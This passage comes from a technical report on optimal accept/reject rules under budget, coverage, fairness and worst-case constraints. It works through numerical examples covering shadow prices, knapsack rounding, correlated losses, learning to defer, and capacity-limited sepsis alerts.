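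They also warn against using the same number for both kinds of limit. Suppose a true discovery is worth 1 and a false one is worth −9. A discovery is worth following up if its chance of being false is at most 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. A list of 100 discoveries of which 10 are false has a total value of 90 − 9 × 10 = 0, no better than an empty list. So a researcher who accepts an average of 10% must tolerate a higher chance of error in a single discovery, perhaps 20% or 30%. The comparisons above, which set both limits at 10%, therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of a sensibly chosen cap.

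In this reasoning, the cap on l comes from a penalty on loss. When benefits differ, the same penalty gives a cap on l/r instead. At a penalty of 3 units of benefit per unit of loss, the decision-maker accepts A, B and C, for a benefit of 0.40 and an average loss of 0.14, but rejects D. Type D has a lower expected loss than A or C, but its benefit of 0.1 is less than its penalty of 0.15.

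## Several constraints at once

Many decision-makers face more than one constraint. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) describes an employment agency that has a fixed budget for training courses and must also train a minimum share of the unemployed, for reasons such as fairness or political acceptability. With one constraint, the best rule subtracts from each case's value the loss it brings, multiplied by a weight. With several, it uses a separate weight for each constrained quantity.

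### A price for each constraint

Let l₁(x), …, lₘ(x) be the constrained quantities and α₁, …, αₘ their limits. The decision-maker maximises E[r(X)ψ(X)] subject to E[lᵢ(X)ψ(X)] ≤ αᵢ for every i. The quantities may be negative, so the constraints can also set minimum requirements. For example, E[−ψ(X)] ≤ −ρ requires accepting at least a share ρ of cases.

The generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns rules of the form

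ψ*(x) = 1 if r(x) > λ₁l₁(x) + … + λₘlₘ(x),

ψ*(x) = 0 if r(x) < λ₁l₁(x) + … + λₘlₘ(x),

with any acceptance probability where the two sides are equal. For any other rule ψ, the argument for a single constraint carries over and gives

E[rψ*] − E[rψ] ≥ Σ λᵢ (E[lᵢψ*] − E[lᵢψ]).

Suppose ψ* meets every limit exactly. If ψ does too, the right side is zero, so ψ* has at least as much benefit as ψ, whatever the signs of the multipliers. If ψ may also stay below the limits, each bracket is zero or positive, and the same conclusion holds as long as no multiplier is negative. If ψ* itself stays below a limit, the multiplier for that constraint must be zero.

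Lehmann and Romano (2022) give these two results as the sufficiency parts of a longer theorem in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, a chapter of *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*. Another part states that if any rule meets all the limits exactly, one of those rules has the highest benefit among them. The last part applies when the limits are an interior point of the set of achievable combinations, so that some rule could still meet them exactly after a small change in any direction. It states that suitable multipliers exist and that every best rule has the form above, except on a set of probability zero.

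The proof of the last part is geometric. Each acceptance rule corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its constrained totals and its benefit. A lottery between two rules gives a point on the line joining them, so the points form a convex set. The best rule for given limits lies on the upper surface of this set. A plane touching the surface from above at that point has one slope per constraint, and these slopes are the shadow prices. At the edge of the set the plane may be vertical, which makes a price infinite. This happens when the loss budget is zero and some cases have positive loss-to-benefit ratios arbitrarily close to zero, because no finite price excludes them all.

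Neyman and Pearson stated the lemma for several constraints but proved only that its condition is sufficient. Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, settled the question of existence and showed that the condition is also necessary under a mild restriction.

### A loss budget with minimum coverage

For a loss budget and a minimum share of accepted cases, the rule is to accept when

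r(x) − λl(x) + ν > 0,

where λ is the shadow price of the budget and ν that of the coverage requirement. The decision-maker adds a bonus of ν for every accepted case, whatever its benefit.

Suppose the decision-maker with the five types and a loss budget of 0.054 must accept at least 60% of cases. Without this requirement, the best rule accepts A, B and half of C, which is 50% of cases. Replacing C cases with D cases raises the number accepted without adding loss. Rejecting one C case frees enough of the loss budget to accept six D cases (0.30 / 0.05). This swap adds five accepted cases and reduces the benefit by 1.0 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4, or 0.08 per additional case.

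Continuing until coverage reaches 60% leads to a rule that accepts A, B, 40% of C and 60% of D, with a benefit of 0.292 instead of 0.30. Because the rule accepts C and D only in part, both types must lie exactly at the threshold:

1.0 − 0.30λ + ν = 0 and 0.1 − 0.05λ + ν = 0.

The solution is λ = 3.6 and ν = 0.08.

| Type | r − 3.6l + 0.08 | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.592 | 1 |
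| B | 0.136 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | −1.22 | 0 |

Both prices are positive and the rule meets both limits exactly, so by the lemma no rule does better.

Types C and D need separate lotteries. If the decision-maker accepted both with the same probability, that probability would have to be at least 50% to reach the required coverage and at most 43% to stay within the budget. Cerulli's version of the rule accepts or rejects each case outright. That works when almost no cases lie exactly at the threshold, but here accepting all of C and D would bring the loss to 0.094, which is over the budget.

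A coverage requirement can also be impossible to meet within the budget. Accepting the cases with the lowest losses first gives the widest coverage for a given budget, and with a budget of 0.054 that coverage is 66.7%. Cerulli tests whether a budget and a coverage requirement are compatible by comparing the requirement with this maximum.

#### Why the ranking moves

With positive benefits, the rule accepts a case when

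l(x) / (r(x) + ν) < 1/λ.

When ν is zero, this ranks cases by l/r. As ν grows, differences in benefit matter less and the order approaches a ranking by expected loss alone. D overtakes C once ν exceeds 0.08.

Therefore, no fixed ranking works for every budget. With the coverage requirement still at 60% and a budget of 0.034, the only rule that meets both limits accepts A, B and D. With a budget of 0.084, the best rule accepts A, B and C. A threshold rule would have to rank D ahead of C to produce the first result and C ahead of D to produce the second. As the budget rises from 0.034 to 0.084, the decision-maker replaces D cases with C cases, so the larger budget causes some people to lose their place.

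If the decision-maker keeps ranking by l/r, there may be no threshold that meets both limits. That ranking puts A, B and C first, so it reaches 60% coverage only at a loss of 0.084. For any budget of at least 0.034 but below 0.084, some rule meets both limits, but no threshold on l/r does.

Cerulli expresses the optimal rule as a cut-off on benefit per unit of loss that varies with the loss:

r(x)/l(x) > λ − ν/l(x).

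In the example, a D case needs a ratio above 2.0 and a C case needs one above 3.33. A single cut-off is too strict for cases with low losses and too lenient for those with high losses. In Cerulli's analysis, the resulting harm depends on how much losses vary and how strongly the coverage requirement binds.

Two cases keep the same order for every ν exactly when l/r and l rank them alike. This makes it possible to say when a fixed ranking survives:

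- If all losses are equal, ranking by benefit is optimal for every budget and coverage requirement.
- If all benefits are equal, or if cases with lower losses always have benefits at least as high, ranking by expected loss is optimal.
- If the coverage requirement is slack, ν is zero and l/r is again the right index.

The second condition holds when the benefit is a correct answer and the loss is a wrong one. A company that must answer at least 60% of questions can still rank its model's answers by their probability of being correct.

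Even when the ranking moves, its ingredients stay the same. Průša and Franc, in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, study a classifier that may receive inputs of a kind it was not built for. It must accept a minimum share of ordinary inputs and may accept only a limited share of foreign ones. Subject to these limits, the user wants as few errors as possible on the accepted ordinary inputs. The best score is

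(probability of error) + b × (likelihood ratio of foreign to ordinary),

where b depends on the limits. Suppose one image has an error probability of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 2, while another has 12% and 0.1. At b = 0.01 the scores are 0.07 and 0.121, so the first image has priority. At b = 0.05 they are 0.15 and 0.125, and the order reverses. When the limits change, the user has to retune b and the threshold but can keep the estimates of both components.

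According to Průša and Franc, an earlier method combined two such components with a non-linear formula chosen by intuition, and the optimal weighted sum consistently outperformed it.

### Constraints by group

*Equality of opportunity*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires a bank to refuse creditworthy loan applicants at the same rate in every group. In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) relax this requirement by letting the rates differ by up to ε. They also limit the share of future defaulters whom the bank approves, and they minimise the share of creditworthy applicants refused within these limits.

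In the report's terms, the benefit is approving someone who would repay and the loss is approving someone who would default. Let group b be the one with the higher refusal rate, let p_a and p_b be the groups' shares of creditworthy applicants, and let κ be the shadow price of the limit on the gap. Approving a creditworthy applicant from b now has extra value because it narrows the gap, while approving one from a widens it. The lemma gives these rules:

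in group b, accept if l/r < c(1 + κ/p_b);

in group a, accept if l/r < c(1 − κ/p_a).

The bank still ranks applicants within each group by l/r, and only the thresholds differ between groups. Fan and colleagues prove that, for continuous data, suitable thresholds exist for any positive limits on the number of approved defaulters and on the gap. If the bank loosens one threshold, it must tighten the other to keep the number of approved defaulters constant, but loosen the other to keep the gap constant. Plotting the threshold pairs for each constraint therefore gives two curves, which cross at the solution.

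Fan and colleagues illustrate the result with a credit score where higher is better. In both groups, the score averages 0 for defaulters and 4 for creditworthy applicants, but its standard deviation is 1 in group a and 3 in group b. The four combinations of group and outcome are equally common. At most 10% of defaulters may get a loan, and the refusal rates for creditworthy applicants may differ by at most 10 percentage points between the groups.

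| Rule | Cut-off in a | Cut-off in b | Creditworthy refused in a | Creditworthy refused in b | Creditworthy refused overall | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the gap | 2.08 | 2.73 | 2.8% | 33.6% | 18.2% | 10% |
| Limit on the gap, separate cut-offs | 3.20 | 2.53 | 21.2% | 31.2% | 26.2% | 10% |
| Limit on the gap, one cut-off | 3.61 | 3.61 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 39.8% | 5.7% |

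(For the rule with no limit on the gap, Fan and colleagues give a common cut-off of 2.56, which refuses 19.5% of creditworthy applicants. Choosing the two cut-offs by the likelihood ratio lowers this to 18.2%.)

When the gap is limited, a common cut-off harms creditworthy applicants in both groups, because the bank can narrow the gap only by raising the cut-off for everyone. It then accepts far fewer defaulters than it is allowed. A common threshold on l/r is even worse, because the score rarely gives strong evidence about anyone in group b. The bank would have to refuse about 95% of creditworthy applicants to bring the gap down to 10 points.

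Whether to limit the gap at all is a harder question. The efficiency argument against a limit is that it raises refusals of creditworthy applicants from 18.2% to 26.2%. At the solution κ is about 0.49, so each percentage point added to the permitted gap would lower the overall refusal rate by about half a point. The limit also lowers group b's refusal rate by only 2.4 points, while raising group a's by more than 18. Lowering the cut-off for b lets in many defaulters, so the bank meets the limit mostly by refusing creditworthy applicants from a.

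Individual applicants in group a have a strong complaint too. An applicant with a score of 3 has a 98% chance of repaying if they belong to a and a 61% chance if they belong to b, yet the bank refuses the applicant from a and approves the one from b. With a common threshold on l/r, the bank would never do this, because the applicant from a has the lower ratio.

Without the limit, however, a creditworthy person in group b is twelve times as likely to be refused as one in group a. Both would repay equally reliably, but the bank's score is noisier for group b. Equality of opportunity concerns qualified people, so it does not require the bank to ignore differences in creditworthiness. Fan and colleagues also argue that a separate limit on approved defaulters protects the bank financially. The bank loses some business by being fair, which they expect to matter more to a new bank than to an established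 one.

In this example, I think the better remedy is to improve the score. If it were as precise in group b as in group a, a single cut-off of 1.28 would refuse only 0.3% of creditworthy applicants in each group. A limit on the gap gives the bank a reason to improve the score, because under the limit the bank loses good customers in both groups when the score is noisy.

*Demographic parity*, another definition of fairness, requires similar approval rates in each group, regardless of who is creditworthy. Its shadow price adds a constant for each accepted member of one group and subtracts a constant for each accepted member of the other, so it works like a coverage bonus. When losses and benefits vary separately, this adjustment can change the ranking within a group as well as the threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) also bases its argument on the generalised lemma.

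### Limits that must hold under several distributions

A decision-maker who does not know which population the cases will come from may want the limit to hold for every plausible one. Each plausible distribution then adds a constraint.

Drug regulators face such a problem when they test whether a new drug is equivalent to an existing one. Suppose the drugs count as equivalent if the true difference in effect lies between −2 and 2, and a trial measures the difference with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence must not exceed 5%. If this limit applied only at a true difference of −2, the best test for detecting identical drugs would declare equivalence whenever the measured difference exceeded −0.355. But at a true difference of 2, that test would wrongly declare equivalence 99% of the time.

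With limits at both −2 and 2, the best test declares equivalence when the measurement lies between −0.425 and 0.425. Lehmann and Romano use the generalised lemma to prove that a test of this form is most powerful against every true difference between the limits. The test still has only 33% power when the drugs are identical, because the trial is too imprecise.

In a selection problem, suppose that the five types have the losses in the original table in summer, but that in winter the expected loss of A rises to 0.32 and that of C falls to 0.20. The same rule must keep the loss within 0.054 in both seasons. The best rule accepts B, 69% of C and 29% of A, for a benefit of 0.224. Each season's limit has a shadow price of 2, so the rule accepts a case when

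r > 2 × (summer loss) + 2 × (winter loss) = 4 × (average of the two losses).

The worst-case problem therefore has the same index as a problem with a single loss, the average over the two seasons. The equal weights come from the solution and are the ones that minimise the attainable benefit. Statisticians call them the *least favourable distribution*. A season whose limit is slack gets no weight.

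Limiting the average loss over the two seasons is a weaker constraint than limiting each season's loss, even when the weights are the same. A and C tie on the averaged index, so under an average limit the decision-maker could accept all of A and B, plus 12% of C, for the same benefit. The winter loss would then be 0.077, 42% over the budget.

*Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (Song, Dulek and Gezici, 2025) proves corresponding results for hypothesis tests with infinitely many possible distributions. The best test uses the average of the densities under the hypothesis if the limit is on the average error rate, and an average with least favourable weights if the limit is on the worst-case error rate. In one example, the hypothesis is that a normal mean lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the error rate is limited to 10% throughout that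 range. When positive and negative departures matter equally, the test rejects the hypothesis below −1.677 and above 1.677, and the error rate reaches 10% at both ends of the range. When negative departures matter five times as much, the cut-offs become −1.559 and 2.027. The error rate is then 10% at −0.2 but 7.3% at 0.2, so only the limit at −0.2 constrains the test.

Song and colleagues also let the objective be a curved function of power, such as its square root, so that raising a low power counts more than raising a high one. The weight of each alternative then depends on how often the optimal test detects it, so the statistician cannot write down the score before solving the problem. Cvitanic and Karatzas (2001), in *Generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma via convex duality*, consider the worst case under both hypotheses and show that a test with the highest guaranteed power exists under broad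 conditions.

### Deferring to a human expert

Some systems do more than accept or reject. In *learning to defer*, a classifier either answers a case itself or passes it to a human expert. The goal is to make the combined system as accurate as possible within limits such as the share of cases the expert can handle.

If that share is the only limit, the system should defer when

P(expert correct | x) − P(classifier correct | x) > λ,

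where λ is the shadow price of the expert's time. The classifier's confidence alone is a poor score for this purpose. Suppose that on one case the classifier is right with probability 60% and the expert with 65%, while on another the figures are 80% and 98%. Deferring the case with the lower confidence gains 5 percentage points of accuracy, but deferring the other gains 18. Confidence gives the right order if the expert is equally accurate on all cases.

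Charusaie and Samadi (2024) proved in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that finding the best deterministic system is NP-hard, even when the only constraint is a limit on the expert's workload. A deterministic system must treat identical inputs alike, so it sends the expert either all or none of the cases that share an input. If there are finitely many inputs and each makes up a different share of the cases, choosing which inputs to send to the expert is the knapsack problem with indivisible items, for which no known algorithm is fast on every large instance.

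Random choices make the problem linear. The system can then defer part of a group, and the solution again uses one price per constraint. For each available action, meaning each possible answer or deferral, the system computes

(expected reward) − k₁ × (first constrained quantity) − … − kₘ × (last constrained quantity)

and takes the action with the highest value, drawing lots if there is a tie. With only two actions, accepting and rejecting, this is the rule of the generalised lemma. Charusaie and Samadi prove that it is optimal, and that suitable prices exist, under the same conditions as in that lemma.

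For demographic parity with two answers, "yes" and "no", the rule again gives the groups different cut-offs. If the groups are equally large and the multiplier on the parity constraint is 0.05, "yes" scores higher than "no" when its probability is above 55% in one group and 45% in the other. The multiplier also changes which cases go to the expert, because the expert's answers count towards each group's rate of "yes" answers.

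Charusaie and Samadi choose the classifier's answers and the deferrals together, because training a fair classifier first and adding deferral afterwards does not guarantee a fair system, even if the expert is fair too. For example, the classifier and the expert might each approve half of each group. If the system mostly defers cases that the expert approves in one group and rejects in the other, the combined approval rates will differ.

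## Finite batches: whole cases, interacting cases and realised losses

The optimal rule for the five types accepts half of the C cases. That is possible in a large population, but someone with a single C case must either accept or reject it.

A batch with one case of each type has a total budget of 0.27, at 0.054 per case. If the decision-maker could split cases, the best choice would be A, B and half of C, for a benefit of 1.5. With whole cases, C and E cannot be selected, because each alone has a loss above 0.27. The best set is therefore A, B and D, with a loss of 0.17 and a benefit of 1.1. No threshold on l/r produces this set, since C ranks ahead of D. The best threshold selects only A and B, for a benefit of 1.0.

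With two cases of each type and a budget of 0.54, selecting whole cases achieves the fractional optimum. Both A cases, both B cases and one C case use up the budget exactly and give a benefit of 3.0.

### The knapsack problem with whole cases

Let dᵢ be 1 if the decision-maker accepts case i and 0 otherwise, and let B be the total budget. The problem is to

maximise Σ rᵢdᵢ subject to Σ lᵢdᵢ ≤ B, with every dᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

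This is the 0-1 knapsack problem, in which the packer cannot take part of an item.

Trying every set is hopeless for large batches, since 100 cases have about 10³⁰ subsets. Dynamic programming is much faster if all losses are multiples of some unit, such as 0.01. Let V(i, b) be the highest benefit obtainable from the first i cases with a budget of b. Case i is either out or in, so

V(i, b) = max( V(i − 1, b), V(i − 1, b − lᵢ) + rᵢ ),

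where the second option exists only if lᵢ ≤ b. In the batch of five, A and B together give 1.0 at any budget from 0.12 up. C does not fit into 0.27 and changes nothing there. For D, the choice is between 1.0 without it and V(3, 0.22) + 0.1 = 1.1 with it. E does not fit either, so the answer is 1.1.

The table needs one entry for each combination of case and possible budget. For 1,000 cases and a budget of 54, counted in hundredths, that is 5.4 million entries, which a computer can fill in almost instantly. Recording losses to eight decimal places would make the table a million times larger. Cacchiani, Iori and colleagues (2022), in *Knapsack problems*, classify such problems as weakly NP-hard, which means that they are difficult only when the numbers have many digits. Rounding the numbers helps in that situation. Karlin, Mathieu and Nguyen (2010), in *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite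 Programming Relaxations for Knapsack*, note that fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best benefit.

So the decision-maker can usually compute the best set, but may not be able to describe it with a score. This is how the best set changes with the budget when there is one case of each type:

| Total budget | Best set | Loss | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | A, B, D | 0.17 | 1.1 |
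| 0.34 | B, C | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | A, C | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 0.42 | A, B, C | 0.42 | 2.0 |

The optimal selection includes case A at a budget of 0.27, leaves it out at 0.34, and includes it again at 0.38, when B drops out. A single ranking would have to put B ahead of A at 0.34 and A ahead of B at 0.38.

### How much a ranked list can lose

Suppose the decision-maker accepts cases in increasing order of l/r and stops at the first case that no longer fits. Call it case k. The fractional optimum accepts the same cases before k and then a fraction f of case k, with f below 1. Therefore

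fractional optimum = benefit of the list + f·rₖ < benefit of the list + rₖ.

The fractional problem also permits every set of whole cases, so its optimum is at least as good as the best whole-case set. The list therefore falls short of the best set by less than the benefit of one case. Karlin and colleagues state essentially this bound and call it folklore.

In a small batch, one case can account for nearly all the available benefit. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two cases and a budget of 1. For instance, one case could have a benefit of 0.02 and a loss of 0.01, and the other a benefit and a loss of 1. Selecting by the ratio of benefit to loss takes the small case first, which leaves too little budget for the large one, so the decision-maker gets a benefit of 0.02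 instead of 1.

If case k fits into the budget by itself, a simple precaution is to compare the list with case k alone and take whichever has the higher benefit. By the inequality above, the two benefits add up to more than the fractional optimum, so the better one is worth more than half of it. No method can guarantee a larger share of the fractional optimum. For example, if two equally valuable cases each have a loss just over half the budget, only one fits, while the fractional optimum is worth nearly as much as both together.

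In a large batch the shortfall hardly matters. The total budget grows with the number of cases n, but the shortfall is still at most the largest single benefit, so the shortfall per case is at most that benefit divided by n. For 1,000 cases of the five types, the fractional optimum is 300 and the list falls short of that by less than 1.

The decision-maker can often recover part of the shortfall by skipping cases that do not fit and continuing down the list. With three cases of each type and a budget of 0.81, stopping at the first case that does not fit selects all the A and B cases and one C case, for a benefit of 4.0. The remaining 0.15 of budget is exactly enough for the three D cases, which raise the benefit to 4.3, compared with a fractional optimum of 4.5.

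That gap of 0.2 is the same for every larger odd number of cases of each type, because the five types allow few ways of filling the leftover budget. When losses and benefits vary more, even the total gap can shrink towards zero as the number of cases, n, grows. Borst, Dadush and Mikulincer (2022), in *Integrality Gaps for Random Integer Programs via Discrepancy*, prove that in randomly generated problems the best whole-case set falls short of the fractional optimum, with high probability, by at most a constant times (log n)²/n. Their proof drops the split cases from the fractional solution, then fills the leftover budget almost exactly with about log n rejected cases very close to the threshold, each of which sacrifices only about (log n)/n of benefit.

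### Whole cases with a coverage requirement

Cerulli's employment agency has a budget and must train a minimum number of people. Its fractional problem has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of permitted choices. With n cases, at least n limits hold exactly at a corner. At most two of these are the budget and the training minimum, so at least n − 2 fix individual cases at 0 or 1. The solution therefore splits at most two cases.

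If the fractional solution splits one case, the agency can drop that case and still meet both limits. If it splits two, it reaches both limits exactly, and the two fractions add up to one because the required number of people is a whole number. The agency can accept the one with the lower expected loss in full and drop the other. When all benefits are positive, this rounding loses at most one case's benefit. Cerulli bounds the total gap by twice the largest benefit in absolute value, so the gap per case again shrinks to zero as the batch grows.

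Cerulli used simulations to measure how quickly this happens, generating 50 random batches at each size from 50 to 500 cases. Costs varied widely and rose with one of the two features that determined the benefit. For each batch, Cerulli used an exact solver to find the best whole-case set, then compared it with the fractional optimum and with the set chosen by a faster method. The faster method searches for a price λ, accepts the required number of cases with the highest r − λl, and then adds others as long as they are worth their price and fit the budget.

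| Cases | Best benefit per case | Gap to the fractional optimum, per case | Shortfall of the price search, per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2001 | 0.0044 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 0.2045 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 |
| 200 | 0.2120 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 500 | 0.2112 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |

The total gap to the fractional optimum (the gap per case times the number of cases) fell from 0.22 to about 0.05, so the gap per case shrank faster than the theorem requires. The total shortfall of the price search rose from about 0.24 to 0.65, probably because the search stops once the unused budget is below a fixed percentage of the whole. At 500 cases, the search still loses only 0.6% of the benefit.

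The same paper tests "rank-and-cut", which orders cases by benefit per unit of cost and applies one cut-off. In 100 batches of 500 cases, Cerulli gave it the same coverage as the fractional optimum and compared the two rules' decisions. When costs varied and the agency had to train at least half the people, the rules treated 15.2% of cases differently. The figure was 0.1% when costs varied and the required share was 10%, and 0.2% when costs were constant, whichever share was required.

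These percentages count cases, so they do not measure how much benefit rank-and-cut lost. The simulation also did not test constant costs under a binding coverage requirement, because with constant costs the best rule trained more than half of the people anyway. For large batches, a score that ignores a binding constraint is a bigger concern than indivisible cases, since it can misplace a substantial share of the batch and the loss from indivisibility is negligible.

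### When benefits do not add up

Suppose a laboratory wants at least one working drug for a disease. Compounds P and P′ act through the same mechanism, which has a 50% chance of being relevant to the disease. If it is relevant, each compound has a 90% chance of working, independently of the other. Compound Q acts through an unrelated mechanism, which has a 20% chance of being relevant. If that mechanism is relevant, Q also has a 90% chance of working. Overall, P and P′ each have a 45% chance of working, and Q has an 18% chance.

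If all three have the same expected loss and the budget covers two, ranking by individual benefit selects P and P′. The chance that at least one works is 49.5%, only 4.5 percentage points more than for P alone, because both fail if the mechanism is irrelevant. With P and Q the chance is 54.9%, which is 9.9 points more than for P alone. Once the laboratory has chosen P, Q therefore adds more than P′ does, even though P′ has the greater individual benefit.

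A score that depends only on a compound's own features cannot account for this. Bai and Jin's diversity measure has the same limitation because it compares each compound with a fixed reference set, not with the other accepted compounds.

Write F(S) for the benefit of accepting the set S. The benefit has diminishing returns, or is *submodular*, if for every set S contained in a larger set T, and every case x outside T,

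F(S with x) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x) − F(T).

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, illustrate this with sensors that each cover a disc. A new sensor adds less coverage when more discs are already in place for it to overlap. They also define the *curvature* of F as the largest share of its stand-alone benefit that any case loses once all the others are selected. Zero curvature means that benefits are additive. In the drug example, P adds 45 points alone but only 3.7 after P′ and Q, so the curvature is 0.92.

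A *greedy* method is the natural replacement for a fixed ranking. It repeatedly accepts the case with the least loss per unit of added benefit, then recalculates how much benefit each remaining case would add. If all losses are equal and accepting a case never lowers the total benefit, the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible benefit.

To see why, suppose the budget covers k cases, and let the gap be the difference in benefit between the best set and the current set. Adding all k cases of the best set to the current set would close the gap. By diminishing returns, the benefits of adding each of these cases on its own sum to at least the gap, so at least one case would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy method picks a case that adds at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best benefit, which is less than 1/e of that benefit.

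With unequal losses, the greedy method can fail as badly as the ranked list did in the two-case example. It again helps to compare its result with the best single case and keep the better of the two, which Tang and colleagues prove achieves at least 40.5% of the best possible benefit. Earlier guarantees for this method were 31.6% and 35.7%, and many papers cited a figure of 39.3% whose original proof was flawed. A version that tries many starting sets guarantees 63%, but for n cases the number of evaluations grows with n⁵ instead of n². For 1,000 cases, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ evaluations instead of a million.

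These figures are for the worst possible data. Tang and colleagues also show how to compute an upper limit on the best benefit for a particular batch, and the greedy result is typically well above 40.5% of that limit. However, the guarantees depend on diminishing returns. If two drugs work only in combination, adding either one alone brings no benefit, so the greedy method may accept neither.

### Expected and realised loss

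A budget on expected loss does little to limit how far the actual total can stray from it. Suppose a decision-maker accepts 1,000 cases, each with a 1% chance of a loss of 1. The expected total is 10. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1, and the total exceeds 20 in only about 0.15% of batches. But if every loss occurs exactly when one shared component fails, which has a probability of 1%, the total is 0 in 99% of batches and 1,000 in the rest. The expected total is still 10, but the standard deviation is 99.5.

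Much weaker links matter too. If every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

n p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where p is the probability of a loss. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 10.4. Larger batches reduce the relative spread of independent losses, but they do not remove the part due to correlation.

One response is to limit the probability of a large total loss. If individual losses are independent and equal to 0 or 1, the decision-maker can approximately meet such a limit by keeping the same ranking and lowering the budget. For example, when losses are rare, keeping the total within 20 in 99% of batches requires an expected total of no more than about 12. For a limit of 2,000, the expected total can be about 1,900, so the safety margin falls from about 40% of the limit to about 5%.

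When losses are dependent, the choice of cases also matters, so lowering the budget is not enough. Suppose a language model draws its answers from ten sources. Each source independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and a corrupt source makes every answer based on it wrong. The operator wants to release 200 answers, all equally useful. Every answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so any 200 of them have an expected loss of 2.

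| Answers released | Chance of more than 20 errors | Average errors in the worst 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from each of ten sources | 0.43% | 29 |
| 100 from each of two sources | 1.99% | 101 |

Only the first selection meets the 0.5% limit. Ranking by r and l cannot identify it, because every answer has the same r and the same l. Whether one more answer is acceptable depends on how many others share its source.

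A limit on this probability also doesn't account for how large the excess is, so the operator can meet it by concentrating the risk in one source. Suppose the operator allows at most a 1% chance of more than 20 errors. Releasing 1,000 answers from a single source meets this limit, even though all 1,000 would be wrong if the source were corrupt. Releasing 50 answers from each of two sources breaks it, because the chance that at least one source is corrupt is 1.99%.

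Limiting the average of the worst outcomes, also called *expected shortfall* or *conditional value at risk*, avoids this. Over the worst 1% of outcomes, the average number of errors is 1,000 for the single source and about 50 for the two sources. Some of the earlier theory still holds under this limit. If the decision-maker can accept cases in part, the test for acceptance again uses a multiplier λ, and compares a case's benefit with λ times its expected loss *in the batch's worst outcomes*. This expected loss is high for an answer from a heavily used source, because that source is corrupt in most of the worst outcomes. But which outcomes are worst depends on which answers the operator releases, so nobody can calculate this expected loss from one answer's features alone.

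### Limited capacity and imperfect compliance

The rules so far assume that the decision-maker controls which cases go ahead. But in many services an algorithm only flags people. Some of them ignore the message, and some people who were not flagged ask for help anyway. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) study how this changes the best threshold in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*.

In the main example, 100 people have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. A person requests the service with probability 0.1 if unflagged and 0.6 if flagged. There are 20 places, and if more than 20 people request the service, the provider allocates the places at random.

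| Share flagged | Expected requests | People served | Average value per request | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

Flagging 20% of people fills every place, but flagging 30% is slightly better because the extra flagged people compete for places with unflagged people, who have lower values on average. Once the places are full, flagging one more person helps only if that person's value exceeds the average value of a request. In the example, this holds until the provider has flagged 29% of people, when both values are 0.71.

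Chan and colleagues prove that, in large systems, the provider should calculate the share of people to flag that just fills the places and the share that maximises the average value per request, then flag the larger share. This means flagging 60% of people with 40 places, and 29% with either 20 or 10. The threshold stops moving once places are scarce enough, whereas reducing an ordinary loss budget always leads to fewer acceptances. If nobody requests the service without being flagged, the provider should flag just enough of the highest-scoring people to fill the places.

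The rule was tested in a simulation of sepsis alerts, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. A physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. An alert raises the chance that a patient needs a place on the assistant's list from 10% to 60%. Flagging a fixed 20% or 40% of patients identified up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time than the best threshold did.

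The choice of model also depended on capacity. Hospitals often compare models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not. A widely available commercial model scored 0.826 on this measure, and a model the researchers trained scored 0.806. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model found 13.1% more cases on average, and up to 22.8% more. It was better at identifying sepsis among the patients with the highest scores, whereas the area under the curve gives equal weight to thresholds the hospital would never use.

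The 10% and 60% were estimated with a clinician at the hospitals, so the size of these gains is uncertain. The results also depend on how the provider allocates places. In further simulations, the rule stayed close to the best threshold when staff gave some priority to high scores, except at very low capacity. If staff can always serve the highest-scoring requesters first, flagging more people does no harm. In the example with 20 places, the provider could then flag everyone and raise the total value from 14.2 to about 16.7.

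## Estimating the score from data

The rules so far use the true expected benefit r(x) and expected loss l(x) of each case, but the decision-maker has to estimate both from past cases. The obvious way is the *plug-in* method, which fits one model for the loss and another for the benefit, then ranks new cases by predicted loss divided by predicted benefit. If both models are accurate, the ranking is close to optimal, but the division can turn modest prediction errors into large errors in the ratio.

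### Where dividing two estimates goes wrong

Suppose each type's estimated benefit has a standard error of 0.05. Type A has a benefit of 0.8, so an error of that size moves its ratio from 0.10 to 0.094 or 0.107. Type D has a benefit of only 0.1, so the same error moves its ratio from 0.50 to 0.33 or 1. An error slightly more than twice as large can make D's estimated benefit negative, which makes its ratio negative and puts D at the front of the queue.

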